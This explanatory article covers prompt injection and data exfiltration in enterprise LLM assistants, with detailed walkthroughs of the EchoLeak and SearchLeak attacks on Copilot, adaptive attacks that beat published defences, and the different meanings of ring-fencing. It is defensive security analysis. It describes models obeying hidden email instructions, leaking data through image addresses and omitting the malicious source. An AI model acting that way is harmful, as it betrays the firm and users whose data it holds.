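# Zero-day vulnerabilities in language model integrations and the ring-fencing of company data

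## Language models inside business systems, zero-days and ring-fencing

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. On its own, it can draw only on its training and what the user types. To make general-purpose models more useful, companies connect them to their mail, shared files, databases and business software, where the models can look things up and sometimes act. Such a connection is called a language model integration. A prominent example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office suite. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024.

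An assistant that can search a company's files can also retrieve them for someone who shouldn't see them. This risk drew wide attention in June 2025, when Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that could let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending a single email. Neither the vendor nor the customer knows about such a flaw until someone finds it, so many companies want to keep some of their data out of the model's reach whatever flaws turn up. This is usually called ring-fencing.

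### How an assistant answers a question

Suppose a sales manager asks the assistant what the firm promised a certain customer last month. The model doesn't contain the answer, so the software around it searches for it first. Microsoft says that in Copilot this search runs through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to the company's emails, chats and documents, and returns only items that the manager has permission to open. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* also lists meetings, projects, the public web, attachments, and the accounts and sales opportunities in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for managing customers. For users with the add-on licence, Copilot's access to work data is on by default, and a button in the chat window turns it off.

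The search results then go into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the retrieved documents and the results of any tools. Retrieval-augmented generation means searching a store of documents and adding the results to the context before the model answers. Microsoft calls this grounding.

The software joins outside text, such as a web page, to the user's instruction and gives the model the combined text (Microsoft, 2025). This matters for security because a supplier's email joined to the manager's question may contain a hidden instruction, which the model may follow as though the manager had written it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft describes detecting it with certainty as an open research challenge.

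What the model writes next may be an answer, or it may be a request to use a tool: run another search, draft an email, update a database. A model that works in several steps and calls tools along the way is an agent. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write one run of an agent as a sequence:

$$E = i_1, \phi_1, r_1, i_2, \phi_2, r_2, \ldots, i_n, \varnothing, r_n$$

Here each *i* is a pass through the model, each *φ* a tool call and each *r* a response. The run ends at the step with no tool call. Results from earlier steps stay in the context, so a sentence from the second search can still influence the ninth tool call. Arceo and Narsing also warn that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of those of the person asking. An outsider could then trick the agent into using its privileges for them, which security engineers call a confused deputy problem.

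In Copilot, the software around the model processes its output before the user sees it. According to Microsoft, that software may run further searches, apply safety, security, compliance and privacy checks, and generate commands for the application.

The last step is rendering, which is one of the places where data get out. The answer is formatted text and can contain images and links. To show an image, the browser has to request it from the server in the image's address, and that address can include data. If an injected instruction has led the model to write a customer's bank details into the address of an image on an attacker's server, displaying the answer sends the details to the attacker. Microsoft lists several other routes that researchers have demonstrated against various systems. A link works the same way once the user clicks it. A tool that can write to a public code repository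 can publish the data directly. In a covert channel, an outsider who can observe whether the assistant called a certain tool learns one bit each time. All of these are forms of exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation.

### Zero-days, CVE numbers and zero-click attacks

A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the people who could fix it do not yet know about it. Definitions differ on whether attackers must already have exploited the flaw. The dictionary entry *zero-day vulnerability* from SNIA, a data storage industry association, does not specify. Google's threat researchers count only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Using that stricter definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, 43 of them in enterprise products. The wider definition suits language model integrations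 better because it includes EchoLeak, which researchers found and Microsoft fixed before publication, with no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. However, nobody can count the zero-days that exist today under the wider definition, because flaws enter the statistics only once they are no longer zero-days.

Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed flaw, so that people in different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. An authorised body, often the software's vendor, assigns the number and writes a record with a description and at least one public reference, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

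Vendors began publishing CVEs fairly recently for software that runs on their own servers, as most workplace assistants do. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had repaired themselves, reasoning that customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) committed the company to publishing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers need to act. Because the commitment covers only critical flaws, a hosted assistant with few CVEs may have had many lesser flaws that were never assigned one.

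A flaw can have a CVE number without criminals ever having used it. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy. CISA counts a failed attack on a decoy system as exploitation because the intruder intended a real attack, but it does not count security research or proofs of concept, even when the working code is public.

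People find far more flaws than attackers exploit, and the gap has grown as people search code with AI. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of CVEs. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco's threat researchers showing that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. Many of the flaws that criminals use are no longer zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 of the previous year. Google's researchers attribute the rise to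 attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks rather than to a flood of new zero-days.

These figures cover all kinds of software and are a poor guide to flaws in assistants. CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code, but a prompt injection can be a few lines of ordinary prose in an email. The agency also requires a remedy that the affected organisation can apply, and customers have nothing to apply when a vendor repairs its own servers. An assistant's flaw could therefore be missing from the catalogue even if attackers had used it.

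A "zero-click" attack needs no deliberate act by the victim, such as opening a message or following a link. EchoLeak counts as zero-click, although it depended on the victim asking Copilot an ordinary question, after which Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with other content. Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who at least occasionally asks for a summary of recent mail or for information about a project, which is normal use of the product. Training staff to be wary of strange links does not protect against an image that loads automatically.

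### An example firm and the people it has to fear

A hypothetical firm's assistant can read staff mail, shared files, a customer database and personnel records. Together, these hold 100,000 sensitive records, such as salaries, sick notes, customers' bank details and unsigned contracts. The assistant works with the permissions of whoever is asking, so the number of records it can reach depends on the user. It can reach very few when a warehouse clerk asks a question, but every salary in the firm when the head of personnel does. An attacker who can choose which employee to write to will therefore pick someone with broad access.

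The least privileged attacker in Reddy and Gujral's threat model is an outsider who can send an email. This person has no account at the firm and cannot query the assistant. They can only place text where the assistant will later retrieve it. The message carries no malware, so a conventional mail scanner has little to detect.

A curious employee who already has an account can ask the assistant what a colleague earns, without exploiting any software flaw. Whether the assistant answers depends on permissions somebody set long ago. Microsoft says Copilot shows users any company data they have at least view permission for, and it urges customers to get those permissions right, including the ones they have given to people outside the organisation through shared channels. A salary spreadsheet in a folder that someone once opened to the whole company used to be safe in practice because nobody knew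 where to look, but an assistant that searches by meaning can find it.

The threat can also come from another customer of the same service. Copilot and most similar products run on infrastructure shared by many organisations, each of which is a tenant with its own users and data. A business unit inside a large company can also be a tenant. Arceo and Narsing consider a malicious tenant who writes queries designed to retrieve another tenant's documents, and a tampered client program that skips the permission checks. They also consider a case without an attacker, in which a buggy tool carries one tenant's data into another's session.

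The remaining adversary is the provider that runs the model, or someone who breaches it. The provider's machines have to process the context to answer the question, and on an ordinary service they hold it in readable form for at least that long. Arceo and Narsing leave a compromised server and a dishonest operator out of their threat model, which is reasonable for a design meant to keep tenants apart. However, a good result against other tenants doesn't show that the firm's data is safe from the provider.

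### Three meanings of ring-fencing

"Ring-fencing" comes from finance, where it means reserving money for a single purpose. With language models, people use the term loosely for three arrangements that stop different adversaries. A firm that buys one, believing it to be another, can be left without protection against the threat it had in mind.

In the strictest sense of ring-fencing, the model can never reach the data, whoever is asking. The example firm might leave its personnel system unconnected, or mark files with a sensitivity label, such as Confidential, that makes the software withhold them. Arceo and Narsing treat the model as an untrusted component that may leak any context it receives, so the barrier has to come before the software assembles the context. A malicious email cannot extract a record that is not in the context, so exclusion stops the outsider, the employee and the other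 tenant from getting the record through the assistant. The drawback is that the head of personnel cannot ask the assistant about personnel matters either.

Products often have a milder restriction that limits each user to the data that user may read. Microsoft counts such permissions among its deterministic defences, which hold however the model behaves. They stop a clerk from using the assistant to look up salaries the clerk is not allowed to see. They protect much less when an outsider emails instructions for the assistant to someone who may see the salaries, because the assistant searches with that person's permissions.

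Another arrangement lets the model use sensitive data, but never while it is handling text from outside the firm. Reddy and Gujral recommend this for Copilot, saying the software should never put mail from external senders inline with internal documents and the user's question. The example firm's assistant could then summarise a supplier's email in a session with no access to the customer database, and answer questions about the database in a session with no outside mail in it. This separation is meant to stop an outsider who attacks by email, but it does not stop a curious employee, who can ask the model directly. It also rules out some of the most useful requests, such as checking a supplier's invoice against the firm's own order. The boundary is also hard to draw, since a customer database is full of text that customers wrote.

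Ring-fencing can also mean that data never go to the model's provider, either because the firm runs a model on its own machines or because software removes the sensitive parts before anything leaves. This is meant to protect the data from the provider and anyone who might break into its systems. It can be hard to tell who the provider is. Microsoft's *AI models overview* distinguishes models that Microsoft hosts itself, where data do not leave Microsoft, from models run by subprocessors, which are outside AI companies that handle the data under Microsoft's contract terms. Independent processors handle data under their own terms, and an administrator has to switch them on.

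The answer can also change without the customer doing anything. In July 2026, Microsoft told administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* that models running on OpenAI's own infrastructure would become available in Copilot on 24 July unless an administrator opted out. Directions on Microsoft (2026) confirmed that the change took effect for eligible commercial customers, and found it unclear how users would tell these models from the ones Microsoft runs. Anthropic is also a subprocessor. Microsoft's *Copilot subprocessor overview* states that subprocessors may use the data only to provide the service Microsoft has engaged them for.

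That restriction is a useful promise about the vendor's conduct, but the data have still left the company. SE Radio's *Sathiesh Veera on Engineering Data Protection Guardrails with LLMs* (2026), an interview with an AT&T architect, starts from the premise that in most corporate deployments data cross the company's perimeter with every prompt, retrieval and tool call. Contracts can limit what a vendor does with the data in training and audits, but neither contracts nor in-house hosting stops prompt injection. A model on the company's own server is still vulnerable to a stranger's malicious email if it can read the same mailboxes and put images in its answers.

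## How text from outside becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection works because everything in the context reaches the model as one text. Suppose the sales manager asks about a customer and the software retrieves four emails, including one that an outsider wrote to turn up in such a search. The software splits the whole context, with the emails, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model as a single sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats this until the answer or tool call is complete. If the outsider's email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the most likely continuation may be one that carries it out.

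Developers insert markers to show where their own instructions end and the user's message begins. These markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and training only makes the model likely to respond to them as intended. No separate part of the software checks that an instruction came from someone entitled to give it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with a similar flaw for nearly 30 years. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the example firm's website has a box where visitors type a name, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database reveal or change its contents. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the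 organisations that lost data to such attacks in the 2010s.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, so the database parses the command before it receives anything the visitor typed. The program then sends the name separately, as a value. If the name contains SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name instead of running it. SQL injection is now rare in websites.

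Nobody has an equivalent for language models. To summarise a supplier's email, the model has to process its words, which means letting them affect which token comes next. An injected instruction takes effect through the same calculation. Stripping out everything that looks like a command would not solve the problem either, since ordinary business mail is full of requests, and sometimes the user wants the assistant to carry one out.

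### The confusable deputy

The best-known statement of this argument is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. He proposes treating the model instead as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges.

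Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy by making the program record who asked for what and check that person's rights. A model keeps no such record, so its output doesn't reliably show whether a tool call came from the manager's question or from the third email. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and concludes that companies can reduce the risk but not remove it. A designer should assume that an attacker might gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with ordinary software outside the model. One such limit is to lower the model's privileges whenever it handles a stranger's text, which is discussed later with the designs for separating data. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model at all.

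This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee, but weaker evidence about how often attacks will succeed. David C writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, which is compatible with a model that very rarely follows injected instructions. Whether that would be good enough depends on how rare the failures are and how hard attackers try, and researchers can measure both.

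### Detectors, training and marking

Existing defences try to supply the distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. One defence is a detector, a separate and usually small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an injection. It's easy to add because the main model doesn't change. But an attack can be worded as a routine office request, such as a note asking the reader to notify a colleague, and a detector strict enough to catch it will also block real notes of that kind. The email in the EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

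Another approach is to train the model to rank instructions by source. Developers typically put their own instructions first, then the user's, and give text from documents and tools no authority. They then train the model on examples in which a document contains a command and the correct response ignores it. It is unclear whether the model learns the general rule or only the kinds of attack in the examples.

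Marking alters the outside text without changing the model. The software puts the text between special delimiters, or otherwise transforms it recognisably, and tells the model to treat it only as material to work on, not as instructions. Microsoft's version is called Spotlighting. Prompt sandwiching, a related technique, repeats the user's question after the outside text so that the model reads it last. Vendors combine these methods. Microsoft uses Spotlighting with hardened standing instructions and a detector named Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

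### What happened when the attackers adapted

Many of these defences looked excellent in their inventors' published tests, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues were too easy. The inventors had mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence, whereas a real attacker who fails will study what went wrong and try something else. The researchers, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each one. Ten of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model misbehave.

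The researchers' attacks all repeat a loop in which they propose a malicious text, score how well it worked, and keep and revise the best attempts. In the search version, a language model writes eight variants at a time. The researchers run each one against the defended assistant, and a second model grades the outcome from 1 to 10. The best and most varied attempts go back to the first model for the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries. In another version, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to beat one particular defence. They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, and shorter attacks scored higher.

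Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with tools for mail, calendars and chat. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for two models. "Fixed attack" is the benchmark's standard injection text, and "tasks completed" is how much ordinary work the agent could still do with the defence on.

| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
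|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marking) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, yet the search attack succeeded in three quarters of cases. A company that had tested only the fixed attack would have thought the model immune. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then completed barely half as much of its ordinary work.

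Unlike the other defences, MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the tool results probably caused it. Once the attacking model had information about how this worked, it wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and 95 percent of them succeeded with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

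Training models to resist injections did no better. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, had a reported failure rate of 2 percent on the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the search attack raised it to 96 percent. StruQ, an earlier method of the same kind, failed in every case tested. Most of the successful attacks on the trained models imitated the developer's own instructions, which the training had taught the models to obey.

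Human contestants collectively beat all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attack had tried, while the search attack beat 69 percent. The best individual who tried all 29 beat 75 percent.

Unlike an outsider emailing a company, these attackers could try hundreds of times and see what the agent did, and the search attack on detectors also had access to the detector's confidence score. But a real attacker can often buy a subscription to a commercial assistant and practise on their own account. Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether a determined attacker could break each defence, without considering the resources this would take. They also left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios.

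### Failure rates in 2026

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made a lot of progress. The longest run of published figures is for Anthropic's Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, the single-attempt rate on a Gray Swan benchmark was 0.1 percent, according to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarises the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model). The tests may differ too much for an exact comparison.

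Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent with Opus 4.8. Smaller models are improving as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic sells for quick, repetitive work.

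Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the weakness concerns text that users paste into the chat themselves. At the example firm, somebody will eventually copy a supplier's email into the assistant and ask for a reply. The email then arrives as part of the user's own message, so a model trained to rank instructions by source has less basis for ignoring any instructions it contains.

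*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in results OpenAI published on 7 October, the model resisted 99.99 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat and 97.13 percent of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks therefore worked. Two months earlier, the success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In June, the older model had a perfect score for content arriving through connectors but 91 percent for function calls, according to a summary by NeuralTrust, a security vendor, so a perfect score on one test doesn't reliably predict how the same model will do on another.

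Differences between uses of the same model can be even larger. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the success rate was 17.8 percent on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

Outside tests also find more failures than developers' best figures suggest. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed attack success rates on the LivePI benchmark ranging from 10.7 percent for Opus 4.6 to 29.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though newer models have replaced both. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.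 PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, while developers have the opposite interest. Some studies involve both outsiders and developers. When Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote up a large public injection contest run by Gray Swan, their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

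### Are models becoming robust enough?

Some people at AI developers think prompt injection is close to solved in practice. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* gives a longer version of the statement, in which he adds that the success rate falls to roughly zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with injection detectors and an automatic check on the agent's actions.

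Nasr and colleagues objected to training on fixed collections of attacks, and noted that image classifiers had become meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks during training. OpenAI now does something close to that. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trains through self-play to find weaknesses and remove them before release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests. The older defences failed because they lacked this kind of training, so their failure in 2025 doesn't prove that today's models would fail too.

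But a very low test score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers will try, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. And attackers don't choose at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to attack Claude Code, its programming agent, in the mode where an automatic check replaces the user's approval. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and never succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in such flaws, then built an attack for that system that worked in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries. The attack never told the model to do anything harmful, which left little for a detector to recognise.

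Both results can be correct, because the firm tested the agent on 72 situations devised in advance and Rehberger found one outside that set. After the progress of 2026, a casual attacker who reuses known tricks will now usually fail against the best models. A company deciding what to connect to an assistant has much less assurance against a capable attacker who spends a week on its own setup.

### A small chance, repeated many times

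Even a failure rate that sounds negligible can matter, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.1 percent, the single-attempt rate reported for Mythos Preview, ten attempts give about a 1 percent chance and 100 give 9.5 percent. A thousand attempts give

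$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63 percent. Only emails that the assistant actually retrieves count as attempts, so an outsider would have to send more than a thousand. A large firm receives that much outside mail in a morning.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and attackers succeed less often than the formula predicts. At a success rate of 4.7 percent per attempt, the formula gives attackers a 38 percent chance of beating Opus 4.5 within ten attempts and a 99 percent chance within a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 percent. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, the formula makes success within 200 attempts practically certain, but the measured rate without extra safeguards was 78.6 percent.

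The main reason is probably that a published rate averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose 1 setup in 1,000 has a weakness that always works and the other 999 have none. The average rate is 0.1 percent, but an attacker targeting one setup gains nothing by sending more than one email. In general, if *p* varies between cases, the formula applied to the average *p* never understates the chance of at least one success, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of *p*.

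An attacker who sees why an attempt failed will make a better one next time. The search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence typically needed only 13 queries to find a text that worked. David C advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the early failures may be visible. Logging helps less if the attacker has refined the attack on their own account.

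Companies' risks are also linked, because thousands of them use the same model inside the same product. Suppose the assistant at each of 10,000 firms reads one malicious email from an attacker, and the average success rate is 0.1 percent. The expected number of breaches is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, nearly every campaign will breach between a few firms and twenty. If the assistants all share the same weaknesses, most campaigns will breach no firms, and about one in a thousand will breach all 10,000.

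## How a single email can take data out of a company

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) got past several of Microsoft 365 Copilot's safeguards, each of which would have stopped a simpler attack. Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, found the vulnerability. Cato Networks bought the startup in September 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

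Suppose an attacker outside the example firm emails its sales manager, who may never open the message. Some days later, the manager asks Copilot a routine question and gets an answer, perhaps with a picture that doesn't load. By then, the attacker's server has logged a piece of the firm's confidential data.

### Getting the email into the context

The outsider could not query Copilot, but Copilot searched employees' mailboxes, and anyone can send email to a mailbox. Permission checks didn't help because they test whether the manager may read an item, regardless of who wrote it. The manager is allowed to read any email addressed to them, including the outsider's.

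The attacker still needed Copilot's search to select the email. Microsoft does not publish how that search works, so Ravia assumes a common design. In that design, an embedding model turns each passage of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software turns the user's question into a vector *q* in the same way and retrieves the passages whose vectors *d* have the highest cosine similarity to it:

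$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. A short email has a single vector, so only questions close to its subject will retrieve it. Aim Labs got around this with what it calls RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) spraying. An attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the search software cuts into passages, each with its own vector. Aim Labs sent a long email with sections on common staff questions, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section.

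Aim Labs had also considered changing a few characters in the text, which can move a passage's vector a long way while leaving it understandable to a language model. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, such changes brought the similarity between a text and its altered copy down to 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't plan the changes. Its simpler method was enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unclear how often an employee's ordinary questions would have set off the attack.

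Microsoft's injection classifier should have blocked the email before it reached the model. Reddy and Gujral expect it would have caught a crude command addressed to Copilot. Aim Labs instead wrote the instructions as if to the email's recipient, and never mentioned AI or assistants. Ravia attributes the miss partly to a shortage of training data, since injections can come in any language or tone and on any subject, and few good collections of real ones exist.

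### Getting the data out

The email and the firm's internal documents were now in the same context. Following the attacker's instructions, Copilot selected the most sensitive information there and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email on its own, so the data had to leave through the answer on the manager's screen.

Copilot's software was meant to remove links to outside websites before showing an answer, but Microsoft's filter missed reference-style links. The model wrote its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that allows more than one kind of link. In the direct form, which the filter did remove, the address comes right after the clickable words. In a reference-style link, a short label follows the clickable words and the address appears elsewhere in the text. Readers see the same link either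 way. A filter on a model's output therefore has to cover every notation that the display software accepts.

At this point the attack still needed the user to click a link. Markdown images come in the same two forms as links, and the filter had the same gap for images. Aim Labs therefore had Copilot write an image instead, which the browser would request automatically.

The browser blocked that request at first. A website can send the browser a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which the browser may load images and other material, and the attacker's server was not on Copilot's list. But the list had 29 entries for images, some of which covered whole families of Microsoft addresses, including those of SharePoint, Teams and Bing. Aim Labs looked for a service at one of these addresses that would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

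An attacker could use SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and files, to get data past the browser's content security policy, which limits the servers the browser can contact. This worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A second route, through Teams, required no action from the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The policy could not block the second request because it came from the Teams server, not the browser.

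Copilot normally lists the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the manager to a strange email. Aim Labs added a line telling the recipient never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its sources. This safeguard failed because it relied on the model, which was already following the attacker's instructions.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, such as the chat history, retrieved files, and the names of the user and the organisation. This is much less than the manager can open. At the example firm, a question might bring a dozen passages from 100,000 records into the context, and a web address usually holds no more than a few thousand characters. But Copilot selected the most sensitive item for the attacker, and each new question that retrieved the email could leak another item.

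Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's fixes may have added one. Reddy and Gujral mention reports of an option to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, though they worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack. They also say Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content.

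### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs calls this kind of attack an LLM scope violation, which it defines as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was the outsider's email and the trusted data were the firm's documents. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets at protected files by running another program with more. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the privileges leaking in the model's context.

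Ravia argues that the narrower term will help people build defences, as happened with buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than the area can hold. Engineers gave a separate name to overflows on the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of which function to return to. They then developed a specific defence, the stack canary, a known value placed next to the return address. The program stops if this value has changed. Ravia hopes for similarly specific defences for language models. Detecting every injection is very hard, but an email that refers to information outside itself is a more specific warning sign.

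Willison (2025) doubts that scope violations are new or need their own term, because he sees them as the same weakness that has always made prompt injection possible. He is right about the cause, and Aim Security was selling a product meant to detect scope violations. But the term describes a condition that software outside the model could check for without anyone having to recognise a malicious sentence. The software would only need to check whether text from outside the firm and data from inside it have entered the same context.

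The part of the definition about consent is harder to check. A manager who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's invoice with the firm's order wants an outsider's text to affect what Copilot does with internal data. Software would have to infer what the manager meant to allow, and the request may not make that clear.

### An instruction inside a link

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) was a vulnerability in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. The data security company Varonis found it and described it in *SearchLeak* (2026). A link to the search page could include a query, which Copilot treated as a prompt and ran when the page opened. The attack needed no malicious email in the victim's mailbox, but the attacker had to get an employee to click the link. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, mail filters and cautious employees were unlikely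 to reject it.

EchoLeak's instructions were in a document that Copilot retrieved, while SearchLeak's arrived as the user's own request, which the model is supposed to obey.

The attacker could also use a SearchLeak link to make Copilot search for a particular kind of email, whereas EchoLeak could take only what was already in Copilot's context. Varonis demonstrated the attack by extracting an email's subject line, which is enough to steal a login code if the code is in the subject. Varonis says the attack could also have exposed salary data, earnings reports and acquisition plans, because Copilot searched with the victim's permissions.

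To guard against dangerous formatting in Copilot's output, Microsoft's software wrapped each completed answer so that the browser would show any web page code as plain text. But Copilot displays its answers while the model is still generating them. If an unfinished answer contained an image, the browser requested it before the wrapping was applied. Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Varonis recommends cleaning the output when the browser displays it.

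The content security policy again allowed a Microsoft service that could relay the data, this time Bing. Bing lets users search with a picture and fetches the picture from whatever address they supply. Its addresses were on the list that Aim Labs had published a year earlier. Bing could relay the data regardless of what Microsoft had done about the Teams relay.

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard scale, where "critical" normally starts at 9.0. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A company that decides which flaws to look into by score alone could have passed over SearchLeak, even though it exposed everything an employee could search.

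### A continuing channel into someone's session

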